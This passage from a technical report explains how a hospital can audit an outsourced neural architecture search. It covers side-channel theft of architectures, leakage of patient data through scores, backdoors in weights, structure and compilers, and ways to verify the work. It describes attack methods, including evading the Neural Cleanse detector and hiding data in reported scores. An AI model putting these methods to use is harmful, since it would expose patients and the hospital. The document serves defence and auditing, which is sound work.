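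The test covered one searched network on the researchers' own machine, and the attacker had to use the same version of PyTorch or TensorFlow as the victim. *NASPY* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2022) removed the version requirement by monitoring two functions in a lower-level library that handles matrix multiplication for many programs. The attack still uses Flush+Reload, so it needs shared memory.

Lou and colleagues collected traces from 10,000 random architectures and used most of them to train a recurrent network that converts a trace into a list of operations. They tested it on 30 architectures found by DARTS, TE-NAS and GDAS. The average error was 3.2%, or about six mistakes in a list of 200 operations. When they added 30% random noise to the traces, the error rose to 11.5%. The attacker doesn't need to know which search method the victim used, but the recurrent network can identify only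 the kinds of operation in its training data.

An attacker with physical access to the machine can also recover the connections, by recording the memory addresses that each layer reads and writes. This worked for all six networks in the test. A remote attacker has to guess the connections, but a wrong guess costs little accuracy:

| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture | 96.82% | 81.07% |
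| Same operations, five random guesses at the connections | 96.44% to 96.77% | 80.16% to 80.95% |
| Random operations and connections, average of five | 91.85% | 72.49% |

The stolen list of operations may be less valuable than it looks from the last row, because random architectures from the DARTS space averaged about 97% on CIFAR10 in earlier studies. Lou and colleagues' random networks may have done worse because their list includes an operation that removes a connection.

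### GPUs and partitioned clouds

Most large networks run on GPUs, which Hong and colleagues discuss only in an appendix. They argue that their attack would still work because the program calls the same functions on the CPU first, but they did not test this. PyTorch usually hands a task to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so CPU timings may reveal little about a layer's size.

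Other attacks measure the GPU itself. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that when customers take turns on one chip, delays as it switches between them can reveal the types and order of a model's layers. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature is meant to separate customers more strongly by giving each partition of the chip its own computing units and memory.

Some information still crosses the partitions. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. Customers in different partitions share the driver software that handles these moves, so one customer's activity delays another's. A spy who timed their own moves for 48 seconds could tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy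 fell to 72% when the classifier was trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

NVIDIA told the team that it doesn't consider this a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse. That seems fair for architecture theft, since telling 20 known models apart is much easier than reconstructing a new one operation by operation. But the same leak revealed how much text a model had processed, to within about five tokens on average, so it isn't harmless to users.

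In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature readings that an NVIDIA GPU makes available to ordinary users. Seven readings a second for two minutes were enough to identify a transformer's family more than 89% of the time, and to tell apart models with different numbers of layers and attention heads. The main tests used an NVIDIA A40. They argue that the attack also works across MIG partitions because the readings come from physical sensors for the whole chip. NVIDIA replied that operators should switch these readings off for sensitive uses, including MIG. The hospital's classifier is probably less exposed, because the convolutional network in the same study drew steady power and showed no distinctive pattern.

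The electromagnetic radiation from a portable device may also reveal which network it is running. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used the radiation from a small NVIDIA computer to distinguish 15 known convolutional architectures, including NASNet.

None of these GPU studies reconstructs a new searched architecture across MIG partitions. Attacks through the CPU cache remain feasible in public clouds, according to *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024), so a company with a valuable architecture shouldn't dismiss them.

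Hong and colleagues suggest defences such as padding the matrices with zeros, adding useless operations, shuffling the order of independent operations and running decoy networks. All of them use extra time or memory, and a spy who watches many queries can filter out the padding and the decoys. Renting a whole machine is simpler, since no stranger shares the hardware. That doesn't hide anything from the operator, who already has the architecture because the search produced it.

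### What the scores reveal about patients

An operator who controls the machines can read the X-rays unless confidential computing protects them. If the hospital trains the candidates itself and sends an outside controller only their scores, the controller never receives the images. Each score still depends on the patients in the validation set, however.

Suppose an attacker has a copy of a patient's X-ray and wants to know whether it is among the hospital's 5,000 validation images. The attacker submits two networks that have the same weights and give different answers only for that image. If the scores are equal, the image isn't in the set. If they differ by 0.02 percentage points (one image in 5,000), the image is in the set, and the network with the higher score gave the hospital's diagnosis.

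Ordinary searches train every candidate separately, and random variation in training would usually hide such a small difference. If retraining typically moved the score by 0.3 points, the attacker would need to train each of the two networks about 1,800 times to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. A trained supernet offers less protection because the program can score many candidates using the same fixed weights.

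A malicious trainer could leak more by hiding data in the scores it reports. If it replaced the last two digits of a score such as 93.42%, it could send one of 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. The 5,000 diagnoses need one bit each, so about 750 of the search's 2,000 scores could carry all of them to an accomplice who runs the controller. Rounding scores to whole percentage points would prevent this, but it would also hide most of the differences between good candidates.

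The final architecture reveals far less. A choice among $10^{18}$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2(10^{18}) \approx 60$ bits, less than eight characters of ordinary text. Trained weights can hold much more, and Pang and colleagues tested their membership inference and copying attacks on trained networks. A hospital sharing its results therefore puts patients at much less risk by publishing the architecture than by publishing the weights.

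### Searching without pooling the data

Several hospitals might want to search for an architecture together without showing each other their X-rays. Federated NAS does this with federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and sends only updates to a server that combines them. Zhu (2020) explains in *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* that the search can aim for accuracy alone or for several goals at once.

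DARTS adapts easily to this: each hospital calculates how its own data would change the architecture numbers $\alpha$, and the server combines the results. Singh, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed such a system in *Differentially-private Federated Neural Architecture Search*. For the DARTS search space, one update to $\alpha$ would contain only about 200 numbers.

Each hospital can use a different design. In *Towards Tailored Models on Private AIoT Devices* (2022), each device searches for the architecture that does best on its own validation data. The extra computation and communication can be a burden. In *Federated Neural Architecture Search*, Xu, Zhao and Bian (2020) reduced that burden on each participant by a factor of up to 200 compared with a straightforward federated search, partly by dropping weak candidates early. They report accuracy comparable to that of a search on pooled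 data.

Updates can still reveal the data behind them. For the single neuron $z = wx + b$, the gradients of the loss $\ell$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}.$$

If a hospital sends gradients of 1.2 and 0.3, the server can divide the first by the second to recover the input, $x = 4$. Averaging over many patients makes this harder, and updates to the architecture parameters $\alpha$ reveal less than updates to the weights, but neither guarantees privacy.

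### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what others see. A randomised procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record is in the data, then with $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ the result can raise that estimate to at most $e/(1+e) \approx 73\%$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

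Repeated scoring weakens the privacy guarantee because, in the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values of separate results add up. To keep the total at 1 over 2,000 validation scores, each score can have an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0005. One patient can change a score by 0.02 points, so the standard method would add noise with a scale of $0.02/0.0005 = 40$ percentage points. Another kind of noise, with more careful accounting and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, reduces this to about 4 points. That is still larger than the gaps between most good candidates, and the noise protects only the patients in the validation set.

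Singh and colleagues add noise to the gradients of the architecture numbers instead. If the participants also exchange weight updates, those updates need their own noise. The paper describes the resulting architectures as "highly-performant", but a hospital can't tell from that by how many points the noise lowers accuracy. The hospital should ask for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and for the accuracy of the same search without noise.

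*DPNAS* (2021) looks for architectures that remain accurate when the finished network is trained with differential privacy. It found that the choice of architecture matters a lot, and its network beat the best earlier results for private training on several benchmarks. One likely reason is that private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every weight. A network with four times as many weights gets twice as much noise overall, so a larger network can easily do worse. The search also uses data, so it needs protection too if those data are private.

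### Proving who owns an architecture

An owner who suspects that an architecture was stolen needs a way to prove it. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) places a watermark in the architecture during the search and verifies it with Flush+Reload, which a thief might also use to steal the architecture.

For example, an owner could fix the operations on four connections of a cell and let the search choose the rest. If all seven operations in that paper's list were equally likely, an unrelated cell would have a one in $7^4 = 2{,}401$ chance of matching. Marking two cells this way would reduce the chance to about one in 5.8 million. Searches don't use all operations equally, so the owner should choose an unusual combination. In a space where most candidates are good, fixing a few operations probably reduces accuracy only slightly.

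To check a suspect model, the owner runs a program on the same machine and looks for the marked sequence in the trace. This check has the same limits as the theft, including the need for shared memory. The owner would not need the trace if a court could order the suspect to hand over the model's code.

The paper reports that its watermarks survive fine-tuning and pruning. This is plausible for methods that change only the weights, because the network still runs the same operations in the same order. Structural changes are a harder test. A thief could replace several operations and retrain, often with little loss of accuracy. The defences that Hong and colleagues suggest against theft, such as adding useless operations and shuffling, could also hide the watermark from its owner.

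Watermarks and backdoors are both hidden features that a supplier puts into a network, but this kind of watermark identifies the design without giving anyone control over the network's answers. It also consists of ordinary operations and needs no trigger detector, so a customer who finds a detector shouldn't accept "it's our watermark" as an explanation. Some watermarks in trained weights, however, are technically backdoors, because they make the model give unusual answers to secret inputs. The customer has to rely on the supplier's word that they serve only to prove ownership.

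## How can a customer check a search it did not run?

For a few thousand dollars, the hospital can confirm the network's accuracy, remove a backdoor from its weights and find most components that don't belong in its structure. More expensive methods can show that the operator ran the agreed program. None of them can show that the program was harmless, because a contractor's scoring code can run exactly as agreed and still favour one architecture.

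### Tests on the finished network

The hospital can run the network on the 5,000 test images that never left the hospital, which takes minutes. If the network classifies 94% of them correctly, its accuracy on similar X-rays is probably between 93.3% and 94.7%. The hospital should also count the errors separately for patients with and without pneumonia, because if only 250 of the 5,000 images show pneumonia, a network that labels every image "no pneumonia" is right 95% of the time.

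A supplier that hosts the model and keeps the weights secret could adjust the model after seeing the test images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making the supplier commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the test data. The supplier commits by handing over a short fingerprint that, in practice, no other weights would match.

Testing a network on ordinary images won't reveal a backdoor. Retraining it from random weights, with clean data and the hospital's own training code, removes a backdoor in the supplied weights but not one built into the network's structure. Google estimated that ten full trainings cost \$2,400, so one retraining would cost about \$240.

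For about \$2,160 more, the hospital can train a ResNet and eight random architectures from the same search space in the same way as the searched architecture. Comparing the results shows whether the search was worth paying for. It also gives some protection against an architecture like the one from EVAS, which used only permitted parts but was less accurate than ResNet-18.

Measuring robustness takes expertise more than computing time. Ten steps of PGD on each of the 5,000 test images take 50,000 gradient calculations, fewer than training uses in two passes through its 30,000 images. The result means little on its own because most networks do badly, so the hospital should also run the attack on its ResNet and compare the two results. Nobody has shown that this test would single out the EVAS architecture.

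### Checking the structure against a list

A short program can go through the network's graph and reject any operation that isn't on an agreed list. Childress and colleagues propose that every search declare such a list in advance, so that an unexplained layer fails automatically.

Checking the names of the operations is not enough, because ordinary operations can be combined to detect a specific pattern. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a 3x3 checkerboard has five white squares and four black ones. A filter with +1 on the white squares and −1 on the black ones outputs 5 for the exact pattern and less for anything else, such as $5 - 4 = 1$ for an all-white patch. Subtracting 4.9 and replacing negative results with zero leaves a nonzero output only when the patch almost exactly matches the checkerboard.

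This detector consists of a convolution, a bias and an activation function, which are on every normal list. It is suspicious because the supplier has fixed its ten numbers, whereas an ordinary convolution starts from random weights and learns. The list should therefore also cover fixed numbers and permitted connections. The reviewer has to read the code that defines the network before training, because all the weights in a finished model file look like fixed numbers.

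### Changes made at compilation

The reviewer usually reads a different file from the one that processes the X-rays. A compiler first translates the network into a form that runs quickly on particular hardware, and an attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. One such attack, ImpNet, inserts a trigger detector without changing the source code or the network's accuracy.

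One recommendation is to keep the agreed architecture as a reference and compare every exported version with it. This is sensible, but compilers that have not been tampered with also change the graph, for example by merging a convolution with the activation function that follows it, so someone has to explain each difference.

A reproducible build makes the comparison easier. If two people compile the same code on separate machines with the same settings, the files should match bit for bit. If both use the same compromised compiler, they will get the same backdoor, so at least one build should involve an independent compiler. These techniques come from ordinary software and are still mostly proposals for searched networks.

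### Tools that look for backdoors

Childress and colleagues sort detection methods into four families:

| Family | What the checker does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Graph inspection | Looks for extra branches, gates and unusual operations | Misses logic spread over many layers |
| Trigger search | Alters inputs and watches for sudden changes in the answer | Takes too long if the trigger has several conditions |
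| Explanation and meta-analysis | Maps which parts of an image led to the answer, or trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models | Needs a visible effect, or similar backdoors to learn from |
| Formal verification | Tries to prove that no small change to an image activates the backdoor | Struggles above about 10 million weights |

A formal proof covers only the changes it considers. For example, a proof that no change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel can flip the answer doesn't cover adding a white square to the image, which might change some pixels by 255 levels.

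Trigger search seems the most practical for a customer with little data. According to the survey, a tool called DeBackdoor needs only the model's answers and a set of clean samples less than 1% the size of the training set, or fewer than 300 X-rays for the hospital. Its detection was near-perfect in tests. However, it searches only for the kinds of trigger its designers thought of, such as patches and blended patterns.

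Researchers have tested most detectors on backdoors in data or weights. Even with these backdoors, an attacker who controls the training can adapt to avoid detection. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) evaded the detector Neural Cleanse just by lowering the learning rate on the backdoored examples.

Detection rates for structural backdoors are much harder to find. The survey reports that one round of the TrojAI competition included hidden branches, but rates the competition's coverage of structural attacks as minimal in its tables. A supplier's statement that its scanner found nothing is therefore weak evidence that the architecture has no backdoor.

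### Running code from a search safely

If a language model writes the candidate networks, the operator should run their code without an internet connection, with read-only access to the training images and no access to other files. Only the score and the trained weights should come out, and a separate program outside the isolated environment should calculate the score.

Loading a delivered model can also be risky. Childress and colleagues cite research showing that someone can hide system commands in a TensorFlow model file so that they run when the customer loads it. The hospital should ask for the architecture as readable code and for the weights in a format that stores only numbers.

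Isolation protects the hospital's other files and makes it harder to smuggle out patient data, but it doesn't stop a backdoor from changing the network's answers.

### Repeating part of the search

To replay a search exactly, the hospital would need the code, the library versions, the data split, every random seed, and every score in the order the controller received it. Childress and colleagues point out that commercial services rarely provide a verifiable log of the candidates they tried. Google's service doesn't provide the controller's seed, so the hospital can repeat only individual trials.

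Repeating a small sample is surprisingly effective. If a share $f$ of the recorded scores is false and the hospital repeats $n$ randomly chosen trials, the chance that at least one false score is in the sample is about

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If 10% of the scores are false, repeating 29 randomly chosen trials gives the hospital a 95% chance of finding at least one false score. At Google's average of \$3.70 per short trial, that costs about \$107. A contractor who falsified only a few scores would start with the top-scoring architecture's, so the hospital should always repeat that trial and those of the architectures that scored closest to it.

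The hospital has to write its own scoring code, or hire someone independent to write it, because rerunning the contractor's container would reproduce the hidden bonus and the scores would match. Random variation in training also limits what the test can detect. If repeating a trial typically changes the score by 0.3 points, the test can detect a bonus of two points but not one of 0.25.

### Signatures and provenance records

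A digital signature shows that a file came from whoever holds a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The supplier's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with the key. The customer computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. A provenance record is a signed statement of how the file was made, including the code version, the data and the machine.

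Childress and colleagues propose extending this to the search itself, with a linked record of every candidate's structure, seed and score. If $r_i$ is the record of trial $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, each entry in the log gets the hash

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

Changing trial 700 would change $h_{700}$ and every later hash. The contractor could still rewrite the log and recompute all the hashes, so the hospital should receive the latest hash every day while the search runs. That would commit the contractor to the scores already recorded.

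The log would prevent the contractor from inventing a history afterwards. It wouldn't make the history true, because the contractor can log a false score as easily as a correct one. Signatures have the same limit, since a contractor who puts a trigger detector in the network can still sign it with a valid key.

### Confidential computing and its recent breaks

Confidential computing keeps a program's data encrypted in memory, so that the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program it has loaded. The hospital could check the attestation before releasing the key to its X-rays. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that this method is fast but requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected environment.

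Attacks in late 2025 weakened that trust. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than \$1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations for current Intel and AMD systems. They also used the forged attestations to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. Another attack, Battering RAM, used a device costing about \$50 to break Intel and AMD protections on older memory.

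Both attacks need physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not promise that their products prevent such attacks. This exception is significant because confidential computing is supposed to exclude the machine's owner, who has that access. It matters less for the hospital, because the contractor has no physical access to Google's data centre. A confidential machine there could still keep the X-rays from the contractor's staff.

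A genuine attestation confirms only which program is running. The trainer it identifies could still contain a hidden bonus or send patient data out through its scores.

### Replaying the training

A verifier can check a training run by repeating a short stretch of it from a saved starting point with the same batches of data, which gives almost exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run and comparing the weights fails even when everyone is honest. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *SciCheck* that two runs from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid results.

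Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, uses this fact. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between, and a verifier reruns the training between some of the saved points. Its designers claimed that faking such a record would take at least as much work as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) refuted this within months. Its attack alters training examples until a step on them appears to lead to weights the attacker has already chosen, which takes much less computation than real training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises.

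SciCheck repeats the idea with tighter rules. The trainer commits to hashes of its saved weights before learning which stretches the verifier will check. The verifier then repeats a stretch that runs from weights $w$ to recorded weights $w'$, arrives at $\hat{w}$, and computes

$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}.$$

If an honest rerun moves the weights by a distance of 10 and ends 0.1 from the recorded result, $e = 0.01$. If the trainer skipped the stretch and recorded the same weights at both ends, $e = 1$.

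If a trainer fakes a share $s$ of the stretches in a run, the chance of passing $k$ random checks is at most about $(1-s)^k$. With ten checks and 10% of the run faked, this gives 35%. Nguyen and colleagues measured 31% to 49% across three kinds of network. They also compared gradient statistics with those from an honest run, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones.

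Random checks would probably miss a backdoor planted in a single stretch of training, because the chance of checking that stretch was only 1.5% to 12% in these experiments. SciCheck as described also doesn't require the recorded stretches to join up and end at the delivered weights, so a trainer could record one run and deliver the result of another. Nguyen and colleagues say comparing the hashes at the joins would prevent this.

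Their networks had at most 500,000 weights, and checking one took 1.5 to 2.3 times the computing resources of retraining it once. The method is therefore a poor choice for the hospital, which has its own data and can retrain the network instead. It makes more sense for a customer who needs to check a particular training run, for instance to settle a dispute.

Jia and colleagues use several cloud providers instead. The customer sends random parts of the training to more than one provider and compares the updated models. Honest providers should return similar models, so a model that differs from the rest suggests that its provider is also training a backdoor. When half of the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of them, and it was still accurate with only three servers. It assumes that the malicious providers don't cooperate or use identical backdoors. It also takes the architecture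 as given, so if the architecture contains a backdoor, every provider would train a model with that backdoor.

*Training Witnesses (2026)* tries to remove the need to trust the trainer, even one who controls the training script and the data pipeline. The customer relies instead on hashing steps that take much less computation than training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a calculation was correct without seeing its private inputs. A supplier could use one to prove that it trained a network on agreed data without showing anyone the data or the weights. The supplier writes the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The proof usually takes seconds or less to check but is slow to produce.

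Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so many computing resources. AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the network. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning for a language model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

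Three of the systems in the table below prove that training steps were computed correctly. Kaizen, from 2024, covers ordinary training, while VeriLoRA and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The system from Liang and colleagues proves how a finished model scores on the auditor's data, but not how the model was trained.

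| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One light fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One light fine-tuning step | Unclear | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
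| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The zkLLMPoT times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. VeriLoRA's proof takes about a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning step.

None of these systems proves a whole architecture search, but Kaizen is the closest comparison for the hospital's search. Training on 30,000 X-rays in batches of 128 takes 235 steps per pass, or 11,750 steps for 50 passes. At 882 seconds per step, proving the training of one network would take about 120 days. The search uses as much computation as 67 full trainings, so proving it would take 22 years on one machine.

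Proving only the final evaluation is far more realistic than proving the whole search, and it suits a supplier that won't reveal its weights. Liang and colleagues caution that their certificate is evidence about one stated property, not about a model's safety or origin in general. For example, a network with a trigger detector could still receive a valid certificate for its accuracy on clean X-rays.

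### What standards and law require

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives customers and suppliers a common vocabulary and describes possible defences. Suppliers don't have to follow it.

The EU AI Act is binding. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use will have to state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, their security measures will also have to address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. An X-ray classifier would normally count as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

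Article 15 doesn't mention architecture search, and Childress and colleagues point out that the Act requires documentation of risks but no specific proof that an architecture is intact. Most of these duties also fall on the system's provider, which could be the hospital itself. Article 25 helps a little by requiring the provider and its suppliers of tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But suppliers of free and open-source components, who provide much of the code in a search, are generally exempt.

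The hospital should therefore write the checks into its contract, which should give it readable code, the list of permitted parts, the random seeds, daily hashes of the search log and the right to repeat any trial.

### Which check catches what

| Check | False scores | Backdoor in the weights | Detector in the structure | Weak design from permitted parts | Change at compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
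| Test images the operator never saw | Reveals the winner's true accuracy | No | No | No | No |
| Retraining from scratch | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Comparison with ResNet and random architectures | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Robustness test | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| List of permitted parts and connections | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Comparing the final file with the agreed graph | No | No | Only if added later | No | Mostly |
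| Repeating trials with independent scoring | Large biases | No | No | No | No |
| Signed log and files | Later edits only | Later edits only | Later edits only | No | If the signed build is clean |
| Confidential computing | If the agreed code is honest | If the agreed code is honest | No | No | No |
| Replay or proof of training | No | Mostly | No | No | No |

The hospital can skip the last two rows unless it wants confidential computing to keep its X-rays private. First, someone independent of the contractor should read the network's code and compare it with the list of permitted parts. If the code passes, the hospital retrains the network, tests it on its 5,000 images, and trains the ResNet and the eight random architectures for comparison. Next it repeats the trials of the winner and its closest rivals, plus 29 others. Finally, the reviewer compares the compiled file with the approved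 code, and repeats this check after every update.

The computing costs about \$2,500, a fifth of the estimated cost of the search. The reviewer's time could easily cost more, but it is the worst place to save money. Of the checks in the table, only reading the structure finds a detector that was there from the start. The hospital would still be exposed to a detector that the reviewer missed, a bias too small to measure and a controller that avoided better candidates. If the searched network is no better than the ResNet, the hospital can avoid most of these risks by using the ResNet it has just trained.
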